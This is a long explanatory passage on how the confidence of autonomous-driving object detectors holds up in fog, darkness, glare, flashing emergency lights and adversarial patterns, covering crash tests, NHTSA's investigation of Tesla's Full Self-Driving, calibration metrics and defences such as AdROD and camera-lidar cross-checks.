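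The amount of pixel change was a poor predictor of how much the object detector's performance dropped. Scattered bright and dark specks alter few pixels but do far more harm than fog, which alters nearly every pixel but leaves edges and shapes in place. A degradation detector therefore can't estimate the object detector's performance just by measuring how much an image differs from a clear one.

Real weather lowered detection scores less in the same study. A detector trained on clear-weather driving images kept 99% of its score in rain and 85% in snow, though many of the "rainy" images showed only wet roads. Darkness had a larger effect, with a detector trained on daytime images keeping 72% of its score at night.

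*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* repeated this kind of test with five newer detectors, trained on 12,424 clear daytime images and tested on 3,134 real images from another collection. Compared with clear weather, the detectors lost at most 3% of their average precision in fog, 19% to 35% in rain, 16% to 24% in snow and 50% to 63% at night. The small loss in fog suggests that the fog in those photographs was thinner than the densest simulated fog. The night-time losses were largest for buses and trucks, but the night images contained only 57 buses and 22 trucks. They contained 829 people, for whom the detectors lost 35% to 49%.

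Calibration error doesn't count missed objects. YOLO11m, one of the five models, found 55% of the people in clear daylight and 36% at night. About three quarters of the people it reported were real in both cases. Its calibration error fell slightly at night, from 0.021 to 0.014, so by that measure its scores were more trustworthy even though it missed many more people.

### A dummy in reflective clothing

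People who walk or work beside roads at night wear reflective clothing so that drivers will notice them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, tested whether the clothing also helps automatic emergency braking. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) describes 167 runs with three 2023 cars: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each car approached at 25 mph while an adult-sized dummy crossed the road in front of it.

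The dummy wore black clothing, a reflective jacket over black clothing, black clothing with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, or white clothing. The crosswalk was unlit or lit to 10 or 20 lux, and US federal guidance recommends 20. The researchers ran each combination up to three times, stopping after two runs if the car had clearly failed or succeeded.

The Forester hit the dummy in one of 53 runs, the CR-V in 84% of its runs and the CX-5 in 88%. The table, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), gives the average speed reduction before impact for the CR-V and CX-5 on low beams.

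| Car and crosswalk lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, unlit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, unlit | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The strips had the clearest effect. With 20 lux of lighting, the CX-5 slowed from 25 mph to about 4 mph for a dummy in plain black, but hit the dummy at full speed when strips were added to the same clothing. The CR-V didn't slow for any outfit in the dark, so the effect of clothing can't be judged from those runs. Under the lights, it slowed for black and white clothing but never for the jacket or the strips. The CX-5 slowed more for the jacket than for plain black in the dark, but less under the brightest lighting.

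Reflective strips on moving joints help people notice a pedestrian because human vision quickly recognizes the pattern of a walking body. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the braking systems may have registered the strips as separate segments rather than one human form, but they call the cause unclear. Two of the three cars had radar as well as cameras, so at least one of the two that failed had radar. The researchers measured the cars' speed but not their internal scores, so the results don't show whether the systems missed the dummy or detected it and failed to act.

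Ordinary safety ratings had given little indication of this problem. The CR-V had earned the rating "advanced" in the institute's standard night-time test, in which the dummy wears a black shirt and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that fixed specifications for dummies may encourage carmakers to design systems too narrowly around them. The Forester's result shows that a car on sale can handle all four outfits, at least at 25 mph.

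Road workers usually wear reflective strips on bright fluorescent material, and the material might keep the human outline visible. AAA, the American motoring organization, later tested the clothing that roadside assistance crews wear, using four cars at 25 mph. At night, the clothing's effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. The same article reports that cars avoided 60% of night-time impacts with pedestrians in ordinary clothes in AAA's 2025 tests, up from none in 2019.

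### Emergency lights that make the score rise and fall

Flashing lights are also meant to make things more visible, but the 16 Tesla crashes into emergency and road-maintenance vehicles raised the question of whether the lights could interfere with a detector. Feldman, Shams and colleagues from Ben-Gurion University, Fujitsu and the University of California, Irvine, investigated this in *PaniCar* (2025).

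Researchers filmed a parked car with emergency lights on its roof, with the lights off and then on. They used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, the camera of a second car from an unnamed maker, and five dashboard cameras with driver assistance features, and ran four public object detectors on the video. In the Tesla footage, the detectors' confidence scores for the parked car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off. With the lights on, the scores fluctuated, and those of three detectors fell below 0.4 at times. SSD, one of the detectors, scored the car 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them on.

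The cause is lens flare, in which bright light scatters inside the lens and spreads over the image. The flare changes the colours of the car around the lights, and it comes and goes as they flash. In one recording, the scores of all four detectors rose and fell about 1.3 times a second. A light sensor pointed at the lamps recorded flashes at the same rate, which is good evidence that the flashing caused the scores to change.

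The size of the effect depended on the lights and the surroundings. With one set of blue lights, Faster R-CNN still found the car in about 90% of frames at a confidence threshold of 0.9. With a red and blue set, a fifth of its scores were below 0.4. Scores also fluctuated more in the dark. In footage from a phone 5 metres away, Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in the dark.

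When Feldman and colleagues added three trackers to Faster R-CNN, including ByteTrack, the output showed the same dips. The dips remained even though a tracker that waits 60 frames before dropping an object should outlast a full cycle. At 1.3 cycles a second, each cycle lasts 0.77 seconds, or about 23 frames at 30 frames per second, and a car travelling at 40 mph covers about 14 metres in that time. Repeated dips can also delay when a tracker starts to follow an object.

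The detectors' confidence scores did fall in these tests, but the system discards anything that scores below a threshold, so it treats a car scored 0.03 the same as empty road. A score that alternates between 0.98 and 0.03 at the same spot several times in a few seconds is evidence that something is there, and software could use that pattern as a reason to slow down.

Feldman and colleagues instead tried to stop the scores from falling. Existing programs for removing flare made the pictures look better but did little for detection, and they were too slow for driving. The researchers' system, Caracetamol, first uses a network to remove the flare from each frame. A copy of the detector, retrained on night scenes with artificial emergency lights, then runs on the cleaned frame, while the original detector runs on the unaltered one. A final step combines their detections.

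On real videos of emergency vehicles, this raised the average score for cars by 0.20 and the lowest scores by 0.33 when the underlying detector was YOLOv3 or Faster R-CNN. It ran at 30 to 50 frames per second, fast enough for a car. Keeping the original detector preserves everything it finds, including false detections, and the second detector can add more false ones.

The study doesn't show that flare caused the Tesla crashes, because the researchers used a Tesla's camera but had no access to its detector. The four public detectors they used had been trained on everyday photographs. They reported the effect to NHTSA and Tesla. NHTSA replied that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded properly to flashing lights. Tesla replied that adversarial changes to the environment fell outside its reward programme for reported bugs. That description fits lights that an attacker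 sets up beside a road, but not the lights on an ordinary police car.

### Crashes in which the warning came late or not at all

In the flashing-light tests, the researchers could see the scores fall. A driver depends on the car to warn of such a drop. NHTSA has been investigating since 17 October 2024 whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving gives that warning in glare, fog and airborne dust. It opened the case, PE24031, after four crashes. Tesla introduced its degradation detection in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone.

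On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage, lists nine crashes, one fatal and one causing an injury. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, Full Self-Driving did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's replies revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

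In these findings, the detector missed an object, and the component meant to detect poor visibility also failed to compensate in time. A detector can report no objects because the road is empty or because the camera is blinded, so degradation detection needs other information to tell the two apart.

The agency's evidence of nine crashes among about 3.2 million cars does not give a failure rate. Investigators started from crashes, so their list would leave out drives on which the system gave a good warning and the driver took over. The count could also be too low, because Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying such crashes consistently.

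Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash itself. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* says the crash killed a pedestrian. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though that doesn't mean it would have prevented them. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

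In its summary for the new stage, NHTSA estimates the number of cars at 3,203,754, up from 2,410,002. It raises concerns about both the original system and the updated one, and adds six more recent incidents for analysis. Electrek says condensation between a camera's lens and its outer cover may also cause poor visibility, and that the system sometimes fails to detect it.

### "Radar Saves Us" and the questions about timing

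On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The fourth is for everything related to a document called "Radar Saves Us", including internal messages, test records and supporting reports. Tesla had already given NHTSA the document during the first stage. NHTSA describes it as apparently relevant to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone.

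*NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, goes further and suggests that Tesla may have known early on that removing radar was risky. The title of the document NHTSA sought, "Radar saves us", makes that plausible but is weak evidence. The document might describe crashes that radar would have prevented, a single test, or an argument that other engineers later rebutted. The messages and test records that NHTSA requested should help settle this.

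The seventh request is more useful for understanding how the system works. It covers how the software identifies an obscured view, for instance from confidence scores or monitoring the state of the sensors, and which conditions it cannot recognize at all. It also covers the time between successive steps, from when the obscured view appears to when the system alerts the driver or switches itself off.

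Those intervals matter because they add up. Suppose a car is travelling at 60 mph, or 26.8 metres per second. The system takes one second to recognize the fog and sound an alert, and the driver takes two seconds to look up and brake. With firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs

26.8 × (1 + 2) + 26.8² / (2 × 7) ≈ 80 + 51 = 131 metres

to stop. In the densest fog that Michaelis and colleagues simulated, an object 131 metres away keeps about 7% of its contrast. A driver who looks up at the alert may therefore see nothing yet, and an alert that comes two seconds later adds another 54 metres. An alert useful in such fog has to respond to the fog itself, before there is any obstacle to detect.

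NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and requests any tests of the effect on safety. A quieter alert annoys drivers less if it often appears without need, but a driver who is looking away can miss it. The agency asks how often two versions of the component that triggers the alert were right and wrong, and what threshold they used.

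In the letter, the agency also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made its cars miss real obstacles more often. The agency had not answered that question in its earlier case on unexpected braking.

NHTSA lists 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. In one, Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post about its difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight. In another, Tesla wrote that the system can drive in whiteout conditions. The agency is concerned that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions were beyond what the system could handle. A driver who believed either statement would have had less reason to watch for such conditions.

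### Photon counting, and the case in December 2026

Tesla's main technical response to glare is "direct photon counting". The company said on an earnings call in April 2025 that this technique eliminates the loss of performance from glare. The name suggests that the network uses the sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture. That could help, because ordinary processing compresses a wide range of brightness into a narrower one and can erase faint differences near a bright light.

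Physics limits what such readings can recover. If the sun drives a pixel to its maximum, the reading contains no trace of a darker object in the same direction. Fog and dust scatter light before it reaches the lens. More precise readings could reveal a car that keeps 7% of its contrast, but they would help less and less as the fog thickened. In its July letter, NHTSA asked for a technical description, test results and a list of the cars that have the feature, so it did not yet have enough information to judge the claim.

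*NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026) adds to Musk's argument about conflicting sensors, reporting that the company tried its own high-resolution radar in some Model S and Model X cars but gave it up because it made the combined signal noisier. The article, which carries a notice that AI wrote it from public information, also reports that version 15 of Full Self-Driving, released in November 2026, adjusts the car's speed in bad weather. Slowing down makes sense because halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter. But the system must first recognize that visibility is poor, which is the ability under investigation.

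Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer the letter or face fines of up to $27,874 a day. On 5 December 2026, 试驾备忘录 still described the investigation as under way. Electrek writes that NHTSA usually completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which here would mean by September 2027, and then either closes the case or seeks a recall.

### A wire barrier and a railway crossing

Two drivers reported failures in August 2026 in which the cameras apparently had a clear view. Both cars were running version 14.3.7 of Full Self-Driving. These anecdotes don't show how often such failures happen.

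In 快科技's *惊魂一刻！特斯拉FSD未识别拦路铁丝* (2026), a Tesla owner describes the car driving towards a thin wire barrier at the edge of the sixth floor of a well-lit, open-air car park, without braking or giving a warning. The owner stopped it just short of the wire, switched the system back on, and says it tried to drive through again.

Thin wire is difficult for a camera even in perfect light. With the focal length of 1,200 pixels used in the painted-wall example, a wire 5 millimetres thick and 10 metres away is

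1,200 × 0.005 / 10 = 0.6 pixels

wide, so its colour blends with whatever is behind it. At 3 metres it is 2 pixels wide and easier to detect, but a network may have had few examples from which to learn that such a faint line blocks the way. Degradation detection would not have helped, because nothing was wrong with the image.

The second report includes dashcam footage, posted by the motoring journalist Lei Xing, of a Tesla approaching a railway crossing at 9 mph while the crossing's lights were flashing and a train was coming. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* that the car slowed but then started to cross, and Xing braked manually. Because the car slowed, the incident is harder to interpret than a plain miss. The system may have detected the lights or the train and then planned badly, or it may have slowed for the rails and missed both.

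快科技's *特斯拉车主拍下惊险一幕！FSD自动驾驶时无视红灯 差点撞向火车* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a Tesla broke through a lowered crossing gate in West Covina, California, in March 2026 without braking. It also cites NBC News's count of more than 40 cases in which Teslas failed at railway crossings. Two US senators have urged NHTSA to investigate these failures specifically. The agency has been separately investigating traffic violations under Full Self-Driving, such as running red lights, since October 2025, when it opened a case after 58 reports.

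## 2019 to 2026: attempts to make a detector's confidence match its accuracy

Temperature scaling corrects an image classifier's scores with one fitted number. From 2019, researchers looked for similar corrections for detectors. Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2019) found in *Can We Trust You?* that a lidar-based detector also gave badly calibrated uncertainties, so the problem is not limited to cameras. Simple corrections now work well on road scenes like the ones engineers used to fit them, but are less dependable on unusual scenes.

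### Why detectors are harder to calibrate than classifiers

A classifier gives one right or wrong answer per image, but a detector can give hundreds of boxes, each of which may have the wrong class, the wrong place or both. The measured calibration also depends on how much a box must overlap the true one to count as correct. In *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020) measured Faster R-CNN's calibration error on everyday photographs. The error was 19.2% when the required overlap, measured as intersection over union, was 0.6, and 32.5% when it was 0.75.

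Missed objects have no scores, so no one can calibrate a detector's scores against recall. Küppers and colleagues therefore calibrated them against precision, the share of reported objects that are correct.

The threshold also matters, because it determines which boxes count. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) used a photograph collection with an average of 7.3 labelled objects per image. One detector, ATSS, returned 86.4 boxes per image. The researchers then added one-pixel boxes with a confidence score of 0 to the output, which lowered the measured calibration error without improving the detector. These boxes are always wrong, so a score of 0 counts as perfectly calibrated.

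Post-processing a detector's output can also change its calibration. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that Faster R-CNN's scores for objects were too low before post-processing and too high after it. Non-maximum suppression may contribute to this because it keeps the highest-scoring of several overlapping boxes.

### Measuring class and place together

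Küppers and colleagues adapted expected calibration error to detectors by replacing accuracy with precision:

D-ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |precision_b − average score_b|

The bins can group detections by position and size as well as by score. Position matters on the road because the gap between confidence and accuracy grew towards the edges of the image, where a pedestrian stepping off the kerb often first appears.

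Grouping detections by size revealed errors that the simpler measure did not show. For SSD, a correction based on the score alone brought D-ECE down to 1.3%. When the researchers also grouped the same detections by width and height, the error was 10.7%, only slightly below the 11.4% before correction. A correction that took box size into account reduced this error to 4.7%. However, finer groups contain fewer detections. Five bins for each of five quantities make 3,125 groups, and the researchers ignored any group with fewer than eight detections.

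D-ECE treats a box that barely passes the overlap cut-off the same as one that fits perfectly. Oksuz and colleagues therefore proposed a location-aware error, LaECE. For one class, it is

LaECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average score_b − precision_b × average IoU_b|

where IoU is intersection over union, averaged over the correct boxes. Suppose 100 boxes score 0.9, 90 are correct, and those 90 have an average IoU of 0.8. D-ECE is zero, but the location-aware target is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which leaves a gap of 0.18.

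Oksuz and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN on unfamiliar driving images. Adjusting its confidence scores with a fitted straight line cut its localisation-aware expected calibration error (LaECE) from 26.5% to 9.8% without changing its accuracy.

Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, removed the overlap cut-off. In their version, LaECE₀, the score should equal the box's average IoU with the real object, and a false detection counts as 0. They give the example of a box around a real car with an IoU of 0.48. With a cut-off of 0.5, the target score is 0 under LaECE, as if nothing were there, but 0.48 under LaECE₀. The LaECE₀ score is more useful for driving, because a badly placed box around a real vehicle is still a reason to slow down. But the planner can't use a single number to separate uncertainty about what the object is from uncertainty about where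 it is.

*Beyond Classification* (2023) tested modern detectors at several overlap cut-offs and found them miscalibrated. Kuzucu and colleagues object to averaging calibration error over cut-offs, because a box can be correct at one and wrong at the next. The averaged measure then requires the same box to have a high score at one cut-off and a low score at the other.

### Flawed comparisons and a simple correction

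Several research groups tried to improve calibration by adding a term to the training loss that penalizes a mismatch between a detector's confidence scores and its accuracy. *Bridging Precision and Confidence* (2023) reported that its version beat strong alternatives, both on images similar to the training data and on images unlike it. Kuzucu and colleagues repeated such comparisons and found three faults in them that had favoured the new methods.

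- Researchers measured calibration on boxes scored above 0.3 but accuracy on the 100 highest-scoring boxes. Cal-DETR, the leading training-time method, had the lowest calibration error only at a threshold of 0.3.
- They fitted the simpler corrections on images from a different source. Isotonic regression fitted that way had an error of 14.2%, worse than the 12.8% with no correction. Fitted on images from the right source, it had an error of 1.3%, compared with 8.7% for Cal-DETR.
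- They had not trained the ordinary detector for long enough on street scenes, or with large enough images. Proper training alone reduced its error from 13.8% to 2.9%, below the 4.0% of a properly trained Cal-DETR.

Kuzucu and colleagues recommend two corrections that engineers can apply to a finished detector. Platt scaling stretches and shifts the logit z before the sigmoid:

corrected score = σ(a·z + b)

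Temperature scaling is the special case with a = 1/T and b = 0. For example, with a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.65 and a score of 0.99 becomes 0.86. Isotonic regression instead fits a step function that never decreases, so it never reverses the order of two boxes' scores. The researchers fitted a separate correction for each class and left out low-scoring boxes that the system would discard anyway.

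The table gives LaECE₀ on German street scenes for a transformer-based detector, Deformable DETR.

| Method | Clear images | Simulated fog |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 20.3% | 18.5% |
| *Bridging Precision and Confidence* | 23.8% | 24.7% |
| Cal-DETR | 21.3% | 20.0% |
| Platt scaling | 9.6% | 11.3% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.0% | 10.0% |

The corrected confidence scores stayed nearly as reliable in fog, but the detector became much less accurate. With scores corrected by isotonic regression, an overall error measure that combines misses, false detections and badly placed boxes rose from 56.8% to 69.5% in fog. In a separate test on everyday photographs, Co-DETR, the best-calibrated detector after correction, still missed 22.7% of objects.

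A correction can also improve one measure while worsening another. On everyday photographs, Platt scaling fitted to minimize D-ECE cut that error from 12.8% to 0.9% but raised LaECE from 13.2% to 16.3%. A carmaker that quoted only the drop in D-ECE would mislead people about how well its boxes fit.

*Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) accepts that changing a detector's training is worthwhile only where rescaling its confidence scores cannot help. Its example is tiny people in infrared images from drones. A two-pixel error leaves a 20-pixel-wide square box with an IoU of 0.82, but a 4-pixel-wide one with only 0.33, so the label "correct" becomes unreliable for small boxes. According to the paper, this is less of a problem for cameras on vehicles.

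### Controlling misses instead of correcting scores

Engineers can also start from the error rates they are willing to accept. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) has them choose one rate each for the confidence, location and class steps. The method then uses labelled images to set a confidence threshold, adjust the boxes, and decide which class names to keep for each object. A strict limit on missed objects lowers the threshold, which leads to more false detections. The method guarantees the chosen rates only on average, over images from the same source as the labelled ones, so the guarantee does not carry over to a strange scene or to fog that those images did not include.

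The same limit applies to ordinary thresholds. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* points out that Oksuz's and Kuzucu's groups tuned their thresholds on familiar images and then used them unchanged on unfamiliar ones. Neither study guarantees a miss rate in the new conditions.

Riedlinger and colleagues tested whether ordinary detectors' scores could be converted into a probability that a piece of road is empty. For regions of one fixed size, the calibration error was 0.99 before correction, 0.54 with temperature scaling and 0.002 with Platt scaling. But when they applied that correction to regions of other sizes, the error returned to about its uncorrected level.

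Even if every pixel's score is well calibrated, combining the scores can give the wrong probability for a region. If a network gives each pixel a 99.9% chance of being empty, and software multiplies these chances as though the pixels were independent, a region of 1,000 pixels gets only a 37% chance of being empty (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The calculation is wrong because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object or the same patch of road.

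### Right on average, wrong in one kind of scene

A detector can have zero calibration error overall and still be badly overconfident in rare scenes. Suppose it reports 1,000 objects, each with a score of 0.99, and 990 of the reports are correct. Its calibration error is zero. But if 12 of the reports came from scenes with an overturned lorry, and all ten errors were among them, then only 2 of those 12 reports, or 17%, were correct, even though each had a score of 0.99.

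Calculating the error separately for the two kinds of scene barely reveals the problem:

(12/1,000) × |0.17 − 0.99| + (988/1,000) × |1.00 − 0.99| ≈ 0.02

An average error of 2% can hide a gap of 82 percentage points between confidence and accuracy for overturned lorries. The largest gap is a better warning than the average, but testers can measure it only if they think to examine overturned lorries separately and find enough of them. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) illustrates the same problem with artificial data, using a correction that makes the scores right on average but leaves them wrong in particular parts of the image.

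Calibration also tends to get worse as images become less like the training data. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested this on image classifiers with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths each. They compared uncorrected networks, networks corrected with temperature scaling, and an ensemble of ten separately trained networks whose scores they averaged.

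| Expected calibration error | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median over distortions | 12.7% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, exceeded by a quarter of distortions | 28.8% | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet, median over distortions | 10.2% | 7.2% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet, exceeded by a quarter of distortions | 16.4% | 12.9% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling still helped, but its error rose steeply with stronger distortions. Ensembles held up better, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Making a single network larger did not have the same effect.

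Newer tests on detectors had mixed results. The corrections that Kuzucu and colleagues fitted on clear street scenes still worked in simulated fog. But on everyday photographs from a different collection, isotonic regression raised LaECE₀ slightly, from 16.4% to 17.2%, though it reduced a second measure, the average gap for individual boxes. Real changes of place and camera may therefore be harder to correct for than simulated fog added to familiar images. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) extends the same measures to three-dimensional detection in changed conditions.

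Software that combines an ensemble of detectors must first work out which boxes refer to the same object. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) explains that the combined score should reflect how many networks agree. If three of five networks report a pedestrian at 0.9 and the other two report nothing, averaging gives 0.54, while keeping the highest score gives 0.9 and hides the disagreement. An ensemble of five also needs about five times the computation of one network. It can catch errors specific to one network, but networks trained on the same recordings may all misjudge an object missing from them in the same way.

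### Objects outside the list of classes

*The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, Günther and colleagues, 2020) tested detectors on images of elephants, which were not among the 20 classes used in training. Faster R-CNN detected a cow with a score of 0.96 and a horse with 0.93. RetinaNet, which scores each class separately, detected a cow with 0.77.

Many detectors have a "background" class meant to cover everything outside their object classes. Dhamija and colleagues give two reasons why it doesn't solve the problem. Training images can include only a few of these countless things, so the network has no examples of the rest. The background score is also often higher than the correct class's score, even for a familiar object, so detectors generally ignore it when choosing what to report.

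On the road, a detector that mistakes an elephant for a cow is less dangerous than one that treats it as background. *Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* explains that training encourages detectors to treat objects as background, because training images often contain unlabelled objects that the network learns not to report.

In 2022, Du, Wang and colleagues proposed a remedy called virtual outlier synthesis (VOS). It describes each known class as a cloud of points in the network's internal features, creates artificial points at the thin edges of the clouds, and trains the network to treat them as unfamiliar, so no one has to collect photographs of strange objects. The method can flag a box whose contents only loosely resemble a known class. It is less likely to catch an unknown object whose features fall well inside a cloud, and it can't flag an object that the detector doesn't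 box.

Oksuz and colleagues criticize earlier tests of VOS and similar methods. Those tests used only 1,000 to 2,000 unfamiliar images, and it is unclear which boxes should count as unfamiliar because ordinary backgrounds also contain unlabelled objects. Oksuz and colleagues instead judged each image as a whole, averaging the uncertainty (one minus the score) of its three most confident boxes. For Faster R-CNN trained on driving scenes, this separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 97.3%. A version trained on everyday photographs reached 99.8% on pictures of house numbers but only 83.7% on everyday photographs of other kinds of object.

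Those unfamiliar images contained none of the objects the detector knew. But a typical dangerous scene has several ordinary cars and one strange obstacle. The three most confident boxes would probably surround the cars, so the system would accept the image as familiar.

Road-obstacle benchmarks come closer to that situation. SegmentMeIfYouCan, released in 2021, shows unexpected objects on or near roads and tests whether a network marks their pixels as unusual. Marking pixels this way can catch an obstacle that has no class name. However, a score for each pixel does not show how often a car would brake needlessly. *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* (2022) points out that two common measures only check how well a detector handles known objects when unknown ones are present. It also asks what should count as an object, since a car's tyre could be one.

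### AdROD: a different detector for every frame

An adversarial pattern works best on the network used to compute it. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, exploit this by generating new detectors while the car is driving. For every frame, a second network turns random numbers into small changes to the weights of an ordinary YOLO detector. If W is one layer's table of weights, the new table is

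W′ = W + B·A

where A and B are narrow tables that hold far fewer numbers than W. This shortcut reduced the generating network from 635 million parameters to about 10 million.

The random numbers also determine how AdROD shuffles the pixels inside each small square of the image, and each generated detector has learned to process images shuffled in its own way. Shuffling breaks up a printed pattern differently for each detector. In a test with altered stop signs, varying the weights alone lowered the attack's success rate from 70.5% to 61.3%, shuffling alone lowered it to 49.8%, and combining the two lowered it to 19.5%.

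The main version, AdROD-I, runs ten generated detectors on every frame and measures how much they disagree. It keeps any box with a score of at least 0.5. It also keeps the ten lower-scoring boxes on which the detectors disagree most, because a hiding attack seldom suppresses an object in all ten. Ordinary false detections tend to get similar low scores from every detector, so disagreement helps separate a hidden stop sign from a false detection with the same average score.

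Wu and colleagues assume an attacker who can print or project a visible pattern but cannot alter the digital image. In the hardest tests, the attacker knows the whole system except its random numbers. The table gives success rates for patterns that the researchers computed using the undefended detector and then added digitally to photographs. It also includes results for a detector they trained on altered stop signs.

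| Target and pattern | No defence | Trained on altered stop signs | AdROD-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 72.8% | 19.0% | 19.5% |
| Person, square patch | 58.7% | 64.6% | 8.8% |
| Traffic light, wide patch | 72.9% | 48.3% | 20.2% |
| Car, fixed patch | 91.3% | 61.4% | 24.7% |

Training on altered stop signs protected stop sign detection about as well as AdROD, which had never trained on any attack, but it did not protect the detection of people. When the attacker also knew how AdROD generated its detectors, the attack's success rate on stop signs rose only to 25.7%.

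Attacks using a printed pattern on a real stop sign, approached from 20 metres, had an average success rate of 2.5%. The rate was much higher in recordings from an outside security challenge, made at 20 km/h with a wide-angle camera that made the sign look smaller. In those recordings, the AdROD-I defence reduced the success rates of two patterns from 75.9% to 31.0% and from 71.9% to 21.9%, but an attack that works in nearly a third of frames is still a serious threat.

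Running ten detectors on a small onboard computer cut the frame rate from 66.9 to 5.4 per second, so a car at 40 km/h would travel about 2 metres between frames. Average precision on ordinary photographs fell from 56.2 to 54.1. A second version, AdROD-II, runs only the ordinary detector until a tracked object abruptly vanishes for three frames, then generates new detectors until one finds the object again. AdROD-II ran at close to normal speed when there was no attack and at 13.9 frames per second during one.

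In a driving simulator, AdROD-I missed no altered stop signs at speeds up to 40 km/h, even when it processed fewer images per second. AdROD-II missed a few at 40 km/h because it had fewer frames to start tracking the sign. AdROD-II can't help if the pattern hides an object from the first frame onward, because it never starts tracking the object. Neither version defends against appearing attacks.

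### Checking one sensor against another

Ten detectors that use the same camera image share its limitations. A second kind of sensor can expose an error that all of them make, as the lidar did with Rober's painted wall.

*RAF* (2026) combines camera, lidar and radar for driving in bad weather, and includes a score for how well the camera and lidar agree. For each small block of space that the lidar has measured, it compares the lidar's features with those of the matching part of the image:

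similarity = ½ × (cos θ + 1)

Here θ is the angle between the two lists of features. The similarity is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they point in opposite directions. The sensors are never perfectly aligned, so the method searches a small window of pixels and keeps the best match.

If a wall is painted to look like a road, the camera's features should resemble those of a road and the lidar's features those of an upright surface, so the similarity between them should be low. A low similarity shows that the sensors disagree, but not which one is wrong. With a mirror or a pane of glass, the lidar may be wrong.

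A cross-check fails if both sensors are fooled in the same way, as Cao and colleagues demonstrated in *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR* (2021). An object's shape affects both the camera image and the lidar's outline, whereas a printed pattern changes only the camera image. They computed small changes to the shapes of objects such as a traffic cone so that the camera network and the lidar network would both miss them. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against the combined camera-lidar systems they tested. They also 3D-printed such objects and recorded them with real sensors. In simulation, a complete driving system hit the object every time.

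This result undermines the usual calculation for backup sensors, which multiplies the two sensors' miss rates, as in the camera and radar example. The calculation is correct only if the sensors err independently, but an object designed to fool both makes them miss together.

The lidar's pulses still bounced off the object at the correct distance. The error arose in the network that interpreted the reflections. A simpler rule that brakes for any solid reflection above the road surface would not depend on that network, but it might also brake for road spray or a drifting plastic bag.

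## 2025 and 2026: driving models that describe the road in words

Many newer driving systems, like Tesla's, are end-to-end, which means that one network turns video into a path or steering commands. They have no separate detector whose scores engineers could correct. A vision-language model takes images and a written question as input and answers in words. A vision-language-action model outputs a driving action, sometimes with a written explanation.

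A vision-language model converts an image into lists of numbers and processes them together with the words of the question. It then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using a softmax at each step to assign a probability to every possible next token. Because these models train on vast amounts of text and pictures, they can name things that rarely appear in driving recordings. But they also learn what is usually true of roads, so they can write a plausible answer that isn't based on the image.

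### What the companies say they use

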